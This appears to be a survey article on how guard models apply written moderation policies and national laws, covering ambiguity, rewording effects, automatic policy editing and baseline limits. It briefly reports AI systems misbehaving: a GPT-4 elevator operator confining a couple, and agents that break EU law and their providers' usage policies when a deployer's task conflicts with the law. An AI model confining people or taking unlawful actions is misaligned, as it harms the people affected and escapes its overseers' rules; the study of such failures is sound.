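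Clauses can also conflict. One might forbid advice on how much of a drug to take while another allows warnings about strong batches. A post that tells people to take half their usual dose because a batch is strong falls under both, so the verdict depends on which clause the reader gives priority.

American law has ways of dealing with vague wording, omissions and contradictions, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting several of them for AI. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide people's behaviour. The omitted-case canon, a traditional principle of interpretation, treats whatever a text leaves out as not covered. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and when two provisions of equal rank cannot be reconciled, another canon gives effect to neither.

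A customer can easily copy some of this. The sentence "anything this policy doesn't forbid is allowed" settles every case the policy doesn't cover, though not always as the customer would like, and a stated order of priority settles conflicts between rules. Vague terms are harder to fix. In one of the Princeton team's examples, GPT-4 operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot from injuring people or letting them come to harm through inaction. After hearing about a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, the model shut a couple inside for their own safety. It later let them out because keeping them there might do more harm, so the word "harm" supported both decisions.

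### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance ("Do not drive above 50 km/h"), from standards, which leave the answer to whoever applies them ("Drive at a reasonable speed"). Standards work better in situations nobody foresaw. He et al. add that ambiguous wording helps people reach agreement, since each side can vote for the meaning it prefers. A company whose managers disagree about political jokes might settle on the word "offensive" for the same reason.

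In the 1950s, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general terms have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of cases where the word alone doesn't decide. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Defining the term changes which cases are doubtful but doesn't eliminate them. If the park defines a vehicle as anything with a motor, bicycles are allowed, but the ban now covers electric wheelchairs, which its author probably never intended.

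A tester can check a guard model's decisions against the policy's text only where the wording is clear. A model that misses a case in this core has made a mistake. In the penumbra, where the text doesn't supply a correct answer, a tester can still check whether the model treats similar posts alike or matches the customer's past decisions.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

Test sets usually treat people's labels as correct, so disagreement between people limits the score a model can reach. Suppose two moderators agree on 82% of posts. If everyone agrees on 64% of the posts and the other 36% are toss-ups on which the two agree half the time, no model can expect to match one moderator's labels on more than 82% of posts. If instead the policy is clear and each moderator carelessly mislabels a random 10%, the two still agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always applies the policy correctly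 will match each of them 90% of the time.

The remedy for disagreement also depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a paper on Apple's machine learning site, recommends quality control for operational mistakes, a clearer policy for ambiguity, and deliberation where annotators hold different values. Asking annotators to explain themselves is expensive, and the reasons that people and language models give often don't reflect how they decided, so the paper instead fits a simple, readable model to each annotator's labels. The model predicts those labels with more than 80% accuracy.

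### Small changes of wording

A guard model may also change its verdict when its policy is reworded without a change in meaning. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tested this at Spotify on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled. GPT-4o-mini sorted the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating", based on a written description of each category. The researchers reworded the descriptions in several styles, tried to keep the meaning the same, and ran each version five times.

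Descriptions with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and wordy ones gave the lowest. A version with altered punctuation scored 78.90% and a concise version 78.97%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their accuracies differed within individual categories, so the classifier didn't make the same mistakes with both. It was wrong about 21% of the time with each version, so if the mistakes never overlapped, it would be right with exactly one version on about 42% of requests.

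Putting the same policy into XML, YAML or JSON, which are structured data formats, also changed accuracy. In a further test, Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy step by step. Accuracy rose on average, though unevenly across categories. Extra text seems to help when it settles more cases and to hurt when it only restates the policy at greater length.

Newer models may be more consistent than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but the rule-order test described earlier suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared.

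### Equally accurate classifiers with different verdicts

Models with similar accuracy can disagree about individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. This can happen without any change of wording. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the model's last layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a public reference model and ran them on four test sets.

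At least one of the 35 versions gave a different verdict from the rest on 34.2% of the posts, and two versions picked at random differed on 8.3%. The larger figure partly reflects the number of versions, since one differing verdict is enough for a post to count and adding versions can only raise the total. The 8.3% matters more to a deployer because it estimates how many verdicts would change if the provider replaced the model with an equally good one.

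The splits were also lopsided. On posts with any dissent, a random pair of versions disagreed about 24% of the time (8.3 ÷ 34.2), as they would if about 30 versions were split against five. A majority vote among several versions would therefore settle many of these cases, but it would take several times as much computation.

The test sets were difficult by design, so disagreement on ordinary posts is probably lower. The reference model's accuracy was 83% on one set and between 58% and 68% on the other three. The versions disagreed most on posts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed on some that the annotators had labelled unanimously, so ambiguity in the posts doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

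These classifiers did not use a written policy, so misreading one cannot explain their results. Training policy-conditioned guard models also involves randomness, so a customer's verdicts may change after a provider's update even if nobody has edited the policy. Customers can check for such changes by keeping a file of already decided posts and classifying them again after each update. Palla and colleagues recommend a similar library of edge cases, including satire and regional references, for testing a new prompt.

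### Binocular labeling

CoPE's training on contradictory examples works only with clear policies. To find unclear passages, Chakrabarti and colleagues developed a procedure they call binocular labeling:

1. A person drafts a policy.
2. Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in words that are as different as possible, keeping the style, format, length and meaning. A person tidies the result.
3. SafetyKit, the GPT-4 moderation tool that produced most of CoPE's labels, labels the same posts under each version.
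4. People set aside the posts whose labels match and inspect the mismatches. For each one, they keep the label that fits the original draft better.
5. They revise the draft with the help of the mismatches and SafetyKit's explanations, then repeat the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels passes 0.9.

For two sets of labels, F1 is 2*b* ÷ (2*b* + *m*), where *b* is the number of posts flagged under both versions and *m* is the number flagged under only one. If SafetyKit flags 100 posts under both versions, it can flag 22 more under only one and still reach an F1 of 0.9. The verdict may therefore still depend on the wording for nearly one in five of the posts it flags under either version (22 of 122).

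The threshold measures how consistently one machine labels posts when the policy is paraphrased. It doesn't establish the agreement between human readers that CoPE's developers require, because no step has two people label the same posts independently. SafetyKit could misread both versions in the same way, such as by treating every mention of suicide as encouragement, and nobody would notice because people inspect only the mismatches. As in the rule-order test, a labeler that ignored the policy would also get a perfect score.

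Some mismatches come from the rewording rather than the draft. If Claude replaces "threat" with "hostile remark", the labels may differ because the meaning has changed, and the team might then revise a sentence that was already clear.

The procedure is still an easy way to find passages that need work, and a small addition would cover much of what it misses. Somebody who hasn't seen SafetyKit's labels could label a random sample of 100 matching posts. If they agreed with SafetyKit on all 100, SafetyKit's error rate on matching posts would probably be below 3%.

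### Contradictions in a published specification

Binocular labeling compares one model's verdicts under two texts, but comparing several models' verdicts under the same text can also expose unclear passages. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) does this with OpenAI's model spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave.

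The researchers started from 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations and generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less, which pits social equity against business effectiveness. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). For more than 70,000 requests, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

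The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the spec. Cases where all five broke it were 5 to 13 times more common in scenarios with high disagreement. Many of these cases involved conflicting principles. For example, the spec tells models to assume good intentions but also restricts dangerous help, and these principles conflict when a user asks for risky information that has a plausible research use.

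Other disagreements came from different interpretations of the spec. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved one answer that pushed back on the user, citing a principle that a model should act like a "conscientious employee". Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the same answer broke the spec because the user had only asked the model to transform supplied material, which the spec allows.

Three judge models had an overall Fleiss's kappa of 0.42, where kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If the judges approve half the answers, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.42 means that two judges agree on about 71% of answers.

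The researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, so the results don't show how often ordinary users run into them. The judges' disagreement also makes the violation counts less certain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training, as well as faults in the spec, may explain why models diverge.

A customer can look for ambiguous clauses by running difficult posts through several unrelated guard models and rereading the clauses on which their results differ. Matching results are weaker evidence that a clause is clear, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

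### Telling the model how to read

To measure disagreement on each rule, He et al. turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude into commands and asked five open models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

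They then tried to narrow the range of readings. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on legal practice and added one at a time to the prompt. The "narrow" strategy keeps close to the wording, as textualist judges do, and the "broad" one follows the rule's purpose. Without guidance, all five models tended to read rules broadly on average, though most of them read a few rules narrowly. A broad reading of a prohibition usually leads to more flags, so a customer who wants a narrow reading should probably ask for one in the policy.

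The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when five models agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two. On the five rules they tested, average entropy was highest or nearly highest without a strategy. They chose those rules because the models disagreed about them most, so disagreement had more room to fall than to rise. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. A strategy can also make all the models agree on a reading that the customer would reject.

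The team also had an AI model rewrite rules. This model proposed revisions, and a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each rule under all 12 strategies to simulate 12 interpreters. The program kept the revision that produced the least disagreement among them. In another version, the team trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning and rewarded it for staying close to the original text. The table shows four of the results, with some rules shortened.

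| Original: the response must… | Revision: the response must… | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture | not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy | not infringe upon anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
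| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The torture rule became clearer largely because the revision requires less. A response about spreadsheets neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but clearly satisfies the revision. (This order follows the paper's list of rules; its discussion swaps the two versions.) Most of the seven people who compared the texts saw no substantial change of meaning in the selected revisions, but a customer who wanted a chatbot to speak out against torture would probably see one here.

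A human reader would hardly find the last two revisions more precise than the originals, yet disagreement fell by more than 90%. One model played all 12 interpreters, so the new wording may simply suit that model. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

### Automatic policy editing

Automatic policy rewriting is now a commercial product. Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (September 2026) announced three tools for customers who have a policy and a set of labelled posts. Policy-only correction generates many revisions of the policy, tests each with CoPE and keeps those whose results match the labels better. Label-only correction treats the policy as the reference and proposes new labels where the old ones don't fit. Automatic mode alternates between the two, starting with the labels, until it finds no further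 improvement.

Policy-only correction can fix real omissions in a policy. If moderators have consistently labelled gifts of pills as violations, adding "or giving away" to the ban on sales may make the classifier's verdicts match their labels. Zentropi is also right that old labels contain mistakes, and that a correct label can become wrong when the policy changes.

On Zentropi's collection of mature policies, policy-only correction raised F1 by 8.4% on average. Automatic mode raised it by 11.2%, but Zentropi scored that mode on the labels the tool had corrected, which can inflate F1. For example, a tool that replaced every label with CoPE's output would reach an F1 of 100% without improving the policy.

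The top score among many revisions is also partly luck. Suppose 50 revisions are equally good and each would classify 90% of posts correctly in the long run. On a test of 200 posts, the best of them would score about 95% by chance if their mistakes were independent, and somewhat less in practice because similar revisions tend to fail on the same posts. Zentropi's announcement doesn't mention a separate set of posts for the final score, so a customer should set some aside for that purpose.

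Automatic mode could also lose the customer's intent. For example, the forum's moderators might correctly label dosage warnings as allowed under its badly worded ban on posts that "encourage dangerous drug use". If the tool classifies the warnings as encouragement, it may change their labels to "violation" in its first step, and the later steps will fit the policy to the new labels. Policy-only correction would be safer here because it keeps the moderators' labels.

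Zentropi describes the result of policy-only correction as "better articulated for machine interpretation". Wording tuned to CoPE may work less well with another guard model or with the forum members who have to follow it. Before adopting an edited policy, a customer could test it with a second model and ask a few moderators to apply it.

### Precision, length and loopholes

Precise rules are easier to apply consistently, but they can cover less than the customer wants. Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a policy that bans calls for violence, defines violence and lists the groups. The precise version leaves much less open to interpretation, but it permits slurs, which the vague version would probably catch. Covering slurs would require another clause, which would have its own doubtful cases.

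People can also evade a precise rule by changing their wording. If the forum bans "selling", a dealer can ask for donations. A standard such as "do not help people obtain drugs" would catch the dealer, but it might also catch a member who explains how to get a prescription.

Each new clause also makes the policy longer, and models handle exceptions badly in long policies. But added detail improved accuracy on average in Palla and colleagues' experiment, so length alone is no reason to leave a clause out. A customer can test a clause by classifying the same posts with and without it, then counting how many verdicts it corrects and how many it makes wrong.

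Palla and colleagues worry that policy writers will come to prefer rules that models process easily, even when those rules suit the platform's aims less well. They compare this to the Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, when standard broadcasting guidelines made local American stations' programming more alike. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that meaning depends on context, time and intention, so moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values. Neither paper measures how much platforms lose by relying on written rules alone, but the concern is reasonable. CoPE's developers, for example, left out rules that depend on an author's intention.

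The choice between a rule and a standard also depends on who can correct a bad reading. A forum with active moderators can use a few standards, but a school app that blocks messages automatically at night needs rules. Many deployers could combine the two, writing precise rules for common cases and sending doubtful ones to a moderator. Large platforms already do something similar by giving frontline reviewers detailed rules and instructions on when to escalate.

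A deployer could find doubtful cases by running each post under two paraphrases of the policy and sending the mismatches to a moderator. If the model flagged the same 500 posts a day under both versions, an F1 of 0.9 between the two would mean about 111 mismatches to review. This doubles the number of runs and won't catch posts that the model misreads the same way both times.

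## Tests of rules that differ between countries

A forum can rewrite its own rule if moderators keep interpreting it differently, but it can't change a law and has to follow the courts' interpretation. Somebody also has to work out which country's law applies to a post, turn that law into instructions for the guard model, and supply facts that the post doesn't contain.

### Whose law applies

Suppose a user in Texas writes a post on an Irish company's platform and somebody in Berlin reads it. The platform could apply the speaker's law, the reader's law or Irish law. If it applies Texas law, people in Berlin will see posts that German law forbids. If it applies the strictest law everywhere, it will keep people in Texas from seeing posts that are lawful there.

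A common compromise is to hide a post only from readers in the countries whose law it breaks. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies Twitter posts from 2011 to 2020 that were blocked in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia, some in more than one of these countries.

Sometimes the law itself determines which country's rules apply. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, can apply to an American or Japanese company that handles the data of people in the EU, even if the company has no offices there.

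A guard model usually can't determine where a reader is, so other software has to choose the policy, often by inferring the country from an IP address. If that inference is wrong, the guard model will enforce the wrong country's law even if it follows the policy perfectly.

### One symbol in two countries

Section 86a of the German Criminal Code bans the public use of symbols of Nazi and other banned organisations, with exceptions for civic education, art, research, teaching and reporting on current or historical events. German courts also allow symbols used in clear opposition to Nazism. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the display of Nazi symbols unless it is part of, for example, a threat, but platforms may ban them under their own rules.

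| Post with a swastika | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Flag with a caption praising the Nazis | criminal | lawful |
| Museum's post about propaganda in the 1930s | lawful | lawful |
| Anti-fascist sticker with the symbol crossed out | lawful | lawful |
| Message threatening to kill a named person | criminal | criminal |

Only the first post changes from lawful to criminal when the policy changes from American to German law. A model that flags every swastika under the German policy would get full marks on a test made up only of posts like this, but it would wrongly flag the museum and sticker posts.

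The German statute isn't a complete policy either. A deployer would have to add a list of the banned organisations and their symbols. They might also have to tell the guard model who runs the account, because a photo that teaches history on a museum's page could be propaganda on someone else's.

### Turning a statute into questions

Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tests one way to make a statute easier for a model to apply. The study covers part of Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred. That part has three requirements. The post must incite hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures. Its target must be a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or a person attacked for belonging to one of these. The post must also be suited to disturbing the public peace.

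One post in the test data calls Germans "potatoes", a derogatory slang term, and says they deserve to be wiped out. This is a call for violence against a protected group, since the law protects majorities too. But von Cossel concludes that it doesn't meet the third requirement, because a majority doesn't face a realistic threat of exclusion. To reach that answer, a reader needs outside knowledge of the slang, the make-up of Germany's population and how lawyers interpret "public peace".

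In von Cossel's method, called Rulemapping, an expert draws the statute as a tree of yes-or-no questions. A language model answers each question using short notes based on legal commentaries and court decisions, and a program combines the answers. A legal researcher spent about three hours building the tree and another four or five refining it.

Von Cossel compared this with two simpler prompts. One only named the law. The other gave the full statute, definitions of its terms and an explanation of how the requirements fit together, but left the model to reach the verdict itself. Each table cell gives precision, then recall, in percent.

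| Model | Name of the law | Full statute | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35 / 89 | 49 / 69 | 86 / 89 |
| GPT-4o | 37 / 91 | 34 / 99 | 83 / 84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28 / 100 | 37 / 93 | 48 / 91 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33 / 97 | 29 / 100 | 73 / 14 |

GPT-4o was slightly less precise when given the full statute than when given only its name. Many of the wrong flags seem to come from a content prior. For example, most models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, including some that only mentioned it. Germany bans Holocaust denial under Section 130(3), but the task covered only Section 130(1).

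Asking about each requirement separately greatly improved precision for most models, but it can also make a system miss more violations. If a post has to meet three requirements and the model recognises each one 90% of the time, it will catch only about 73% of violations, assuming its mistakes are independent. GPT-5 mini's recall fell to 14%, evidently because it answered "no" far too often.

The comparison probably makes Rulemapping look better than it is. The correct labels come from a similar procedure, in which annotators judged 15 elements of the offence and a formula combined their answers. Von Cossel also left out the 132 posts on which the two lay annotators disagreed, and is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group as well as a Max Planck Institute. On 102 posts that a legal expert labelled, GPT-4o's precision was still much higher with separate questions (62%) than with the full statute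 (29%), but only nine of those posts broke the law.

Other studies found smaller benefits, or none. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) trained classifiers on EU hate-speech law. Predicting the target and the conduct separately raised F1 from 39% to 42%. In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) gave models German law at different levels of detail, and the models did better with the more abstract versions.

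Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested newer models on Germany's laws against insult and defamation, using 3,263 German tweets. About 13% of the tweets were criminal under a scheme of six yes-or-no decisions. The researchers gave four open models either the titles of the laws, a description of the offences, all six decisions in one prompt, or each decision in a separate prompt.

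Averaged across the models, macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for criminal and lawful posts) rose from 0.534 with titles to 0.592 with separate prompts. The choice of model mattered far more. Gemma-4 26B had the best result, 0.733, with all six decisions in one prompt. In 1,000 such tweets, that setup would flag about 216, of which 96 would be criminal, and would miss another 34 criminal ones.

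GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when it was given only the titles of the laws and no worked examples, which is lower than the score of about 0.465 that a program would get by never flagging anything. Even a strong general-purpose model may therefore need more than the name of a law. Gnadt and colleagues consider the systems they tested suitable for triage but not for moderating alone.

The labels also only approximate guilt. Intentional defamation requires the speaker to know that a claim is false, which is rarely clear from a tweet. The annotators had to decide from the text alone, without the evidence a court would hear.

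### GuardSet-X and the EU AI Act

GuardSet-X (also published as Poly-Guard), which supplied the examples for the rule-order test described earlier, draws on a much wider range of laws and policies. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 documents, including the EU AI Act, the GDPR, platforms' community guidelines and companies' codes of conduct. Their general procedure used GPT-4o to extract a list of prohibited actions from each document, split compound rules into single ones, merge duplicates and group the resulting rules into risk categories. The AI Act yielded 88 rules in 27 categories.

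Language models with weak safety training then wrote requests that break a given rule, and other prompts produced similar requests that comply with it. For the AI Act, the researchers also used an online compliance checker, a questionnaire that determines which legal duties apply to an organisation's AI system. They turned sets of answers that described a prohibited system into requests. In one example, a startup's chief technology officer politely asks for help with software that rates citizens on their finances and social behaviour. The request contains no threats or slurs, so a guard model that screens for familiar kinds of harm could easily miss it.

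Llama Guard 2 had an average F1 of 0.478 on the AI Act requests, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had 0.283. Llama Guard 4, a newer model, scored 0.053. The best of the 19 systems, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B, scored 0.679. About half of the benchmark's examples are violations, so flagging every request would give an F1 of about 0.667, almost as high as the best result.

These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness. Kang and colleagues ran the guard models in their default configurations, so a model with a fixed taxonomy classified the requests by its own categories instead of the AI Act's rules. Llama Guard 4's low score shows that its built-in categories don't cover social scoring and similar practices. The test didn't measure whether the model would apply a rule against social scoring if a customer supplied one.

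LPG, the model that names the clause a piece of content breaks, did have rules in its prompt when its developers used GuardSet-X. Their results are better evidence of faithfulness, but they didn't swap one country's law for another's.

GuardSet-X may also lose part of the law when it extracts rules. It prompts GPT-4o to list prohibited actions, which suits a platform's list of bans, but statutes often pair a ban with exceptions. For example, the AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places but allows it in some searches for missing people. A rule that keeps only the ban would make some lawful requests look like violations. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their sources are Western institutions and global platforms, so the benchmark doesn't measure how guard models handle the laws of most other countries.

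### One model under several countries' laws

A counterfactual policy test of legal rules would have one guard model judge the same posts under several countries' laws. Few published studies resemble this. The closest is *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which used the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom.

Three people with training in law or criminology read the Greek, Italian and UK laws and judged 100 hateful English tweets about women or immigrants. The Italian law doesn't cover gender, so most of the misogynistic tweets fell outside it, although they might be punishable in Greece or the UK. The annotators considered many of the tweets about immigrants lawful in Greece and Italy but prosecutable in the UK.

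But the annotators also disagreed with each other. Their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42 for the Italian law, 0.43 for the UK law and 0.19 for the Greek law. One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two annotators saw no clear racial motive, while the third considered the political climate and the reference to the wall on the Mexican border, and judged the tweet prosecutable. The policy didn't specify whether annotators should use such background knowledge.

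Korre and colleagues therefore asked models to predict how many of the three annotators, from none to all, would call a tweet prosecutable. They tested Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-70B with and without the text of the law. With the law but no worked examples, the models' predictions were off by an average of 1.07 to 1.94 annotators. Always predicting "none" would have been more accurate, with an average error of 0.76 for Greece and Italy and 0.68 for the UK.

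Some prompts also included labelled tweets as examples, which generally helped. Adding the law reduced the average error in 16 of the 30 published comparisons, increased it in 13 and made no difference in one. These results support the researchers' conclusion that the models often relied on what they had learned in training instead of the law in the prompt.

The models were fairly weak for 2024, and 100 tweets is a small sample, so the study is a poor guide to current guard models. The study also reports error scores separately for each country, so they don't show how often a model changed its verdict on a misogynistic tweet when the Italian law replaced the Greek one, which is the result a deployer would need.

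Newer benchmarks cover more than one country's laws but don't test guard models. *CrossLex* (2026) has multiple-choice questions about the law in China, California and Germany. Some of the wrong answers confuse jurisdictions or swap their rules, so the benchmark can detect a model that recalls a rule correctly but applies it in the wrong jurisdiction. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) builds illegal requests from Chinese and American court judgments and tests how AI assistants respond. Moderation researchers could combine these approaches by taking posts from real court cases and checking whether a model flags them under the wrong country's rule.

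### Posts and policies in different languages

An international platform may write its policy in English and apply it to posts in Turkish or German. If the model gives a wrong verdict, it may have misinterpreted the post, or it may have interpreted both texts correctly but misapplied the policy.

The cross-country studies don't separate these problems. Korre and colleagues used English tweets and English translations of the Greek and Italian laws. The posts that Yadav and colleagues studied are all in English, including those blocked in Turkey and Russia. Von Cossel cites LEXam, a benchmark of law exam questions in English and German, on which models did worse in German. That gives some reason to expect problems, but answering exam questions differs from moderating posts.

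A deployer could test this by preparing its policy and a set of labelled posts in two languages, such as English and Turkish, then running all four combinations. If accuracy is lower on Turkish posts regardless of the policy's language, the model is probably worse at classifying Turkish text. If accuracy falls only when the two languages differ, the model probably applies a policy less accurately to posts in another language, and translating the policy may help.

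Translated posts need careful checking, because an insult can disappear in translation. "Kartoffel" is a slur for ethnic Germans in some contexts, but most English speakers wouldn't recognise "potato" as one. Legal terms can be just as hard to translate. An English word like "insult" may cover more or less than the offence in the German code. It would be safer to start with posts originally written in each language and have local lawyers label them.

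### Agents told to obey EU law

AI agents can also break the law themselves. The Aithos Foundation tested this in 2026 with simulated businesses in which agents could send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. Its report, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, covers ten scenarios based on the AI Act or the GDPR. In one, a telecom company tells its agent to collect lifestyle data for advertisers during a routine plan upgrade. In another, an executive has an AI assistant book a dentist appointment without telling the receptionist that it is an AI.

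The foundation ran the scenarios again with much more detailed instructions. The new instructions named the jurisdiction, told the agent to follow EU law and its provider's usage policy, quoted the relevant statutes, and gave examples of violations, including the patterns used in the test. Average legal compliance rose from 31% to only 44%. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model exceeded 39%.

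The experiment tests agents rather than classifiers. An agent has a task to finish, and here the task conflicts with the law. One reader of the report objected that the deployer was ordering the agent to do something illegal while also telling it to obey the law. Another replied that this happens in real companies, where the legal department might write one instruction and the marketing department another. Both are right, and the result is best read as a measure of which of two conflicting instructions the agent follows.

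A guard model that only judges the agent's actions doesn't have the same reason to break the rule, so it might do better with the same statutes, but the foundation deliberately tested instructions without guard models or human reviewers. The test shows that quoting the law and giving close examples of violations doesn't guarantee compliance, so a guard model may also misapply a statute that is in its prompt.

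The agents also broke their own providers' usage policies, with rates ranging from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. These figures are less certain than the legal ones because many usage policies are vague and the policy verdicts came straight from AI judges, while a compliance lawyer helped check the legal verdicts.

### The dispute over local enforcement

People who favour country-specific enforcement can argue that if a platform applies one set of rules worldwide, its managers decide what Germans may say about Nazism, although German voters have elected a parliament to do that. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to act on illegal content. Hiding a post only where it's unlawful leaves it visible everywhere else. A written policy can also include exceptions for museums and journalists that a simple image filter would miss.

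Over-removal is a serious objection because most posts are lawful. In von Cossel's main test, Mistral Large with separate questions wrongly flagged about 11 of roughly 790 lawful posts, or 1.4%. If a platform had 100 criminal posts in every 100,000 and the model performed equally well there, it would catch 89 of them and wrongly flag about 1,400 lawful ones, so only one flag in 17 would be right. The real share would probably be higher, since ordinary posts about food or football are easier to judge than the test posts. But a system that does well in a test can still remove far more lawful speech than criminal speech if nobody reviews its flags.

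The other main objection is that some laws are repressive, and greater accuracy doesn't solve that problem. If a law bans criticism of the government, a guard model that enforces it more faithfully will suppress more criticism. Yadav and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the blocked Twitter posts by the likely reason for blocking them. Harmful content such as racism was the largest category in Germany and France, while political censorship was the largest in India and Turkey. One post blocked in India alleged that cluster bombs had been used against civilians in Kashmir.

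A government or platform with enough examples of its past blocking decisions can automate similar decisions without writing a policy. Yadav and colleagues trained small models on past blocking decisions, and the best model predicted those decisions with an F1 of about 93%. GPT-4o, without that training, was right about 53% of the time on a smaller set. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek, warns that national rules can turn moderation into a "potential tool of ideological enforcement".

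Policy-conditioned guard models could make repression easier because a platform would no longer need to collect thousands of labeled examples to enforce a new ban. It could add a paragraph to its policy the same day instead. It would also find it harder to tell a government that the request is technically impractical.

This makes the decision to accept a law more important than the accuracy of the model that enforces it. A platform could require a court order before adding a country's rule, and refuse some rules even if that means leaving the country. It could also tell users which law led to a removal and let them appeal to a person. If the platform publishes its written policies, outsiders can read exactly what each government has asked it to block, which is an advantage over classifiers trained on past removals.

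## Customer rules that conflict with a provider's baseline limits

Companies that supply AI models often set baseline limits, prohibitions that a customer can't remove. Some repeat the law, and others reflect the provider's own view of what is too dangerous. If a guard model keeps blocking a post that the customer's policy permits, the model may have misapplied the policy, or it may have applied the policy correctly and a baseline limit may have overridden the result.

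### Two agreements and two conflicts

A customer's rules and the provider's baseline can each allow or ban a kind of post, which gives four cases. The table shows these cases for the harm-reduction forum, assuming the baseline bans all advice on taking illegal drugs.

| | Baseline allows | Baseline bans |
|---|---|---|
| Forum allows | Directions to a drug-testing service | Dosage warnings |
| Forum bans | Advertisements for rehab clinics | Offers to sell drugs |

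The forum and the provider agree about testing services and drug sales, but they conflict over clinic advertisements and dosage warnings. In principle, the forum's ban on the advertisements stands, because a baseline restricts what customers may allow and doesn't require them to allow anything. The baseline takes priority on dosage warnings, so the forum loses posts that it exists to host.

A system with a baseline should therefore block whatever the provider or the customer bans, which makes faithfulness harder to measure. If a tester replaces the school app's policy with the forum's, the dosage warnings stay blocked and the flip rate is zero, even if the guard model interpreted both policies correctly. A strong content prior would produce the same result, so the tester can't tell whether the baseline or the prior caused it unless the system reports the baseline's verdict separately from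 the customer policy's.

### Four ways to build a baseline

The simplest design has no baseline. OpenAI takes this approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, stating that "the developer always decides what policy to use". ROOST, which helped to test the model, counts this as a strength because organisations don't have to adopt OpenAI's standards and can change their own quickly when a new kind of harm appears. OpenAI probably couldn't enforce much of a baseline anyway, since anyone can download and modify the model. The drawback is that if a customer carelessly leaves something out of a policy, such as a ban on threats, no baseline rule covers it.

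A provider can instead run a separate classifier that the customer can't edit, and block a post if either model flags it. Suppose the baseline classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate posts and the guard model wrongly flags 2%. If their mistakes are independent, 97.02% of legitimate posts pass both (0.99 × 0.98), so the combined false positive rate is 2.98%. The rate would be 2% if the baseline classifier's mistakes were all on posts that the guard model also flagged, and 3% if the two never made a mistake on the same post. But the pair also catches more of what both the provider and the customer ban. If each independently catches 90% of drug sales, together they catch 99%.

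These rates cover mistakes but not conflicts, which can harm a customer more. Suppose 5% of the forum's legitimate posts are dosage warnings, and the baseline classifier flags 90% of them, as its rules require. If the error rates on all other posts stay the same, the forum loses about 7.3% of its legitimate posts, and about three fifths of the lost posts are dosage warnings. The provider would count most of these removals as correct decisions.

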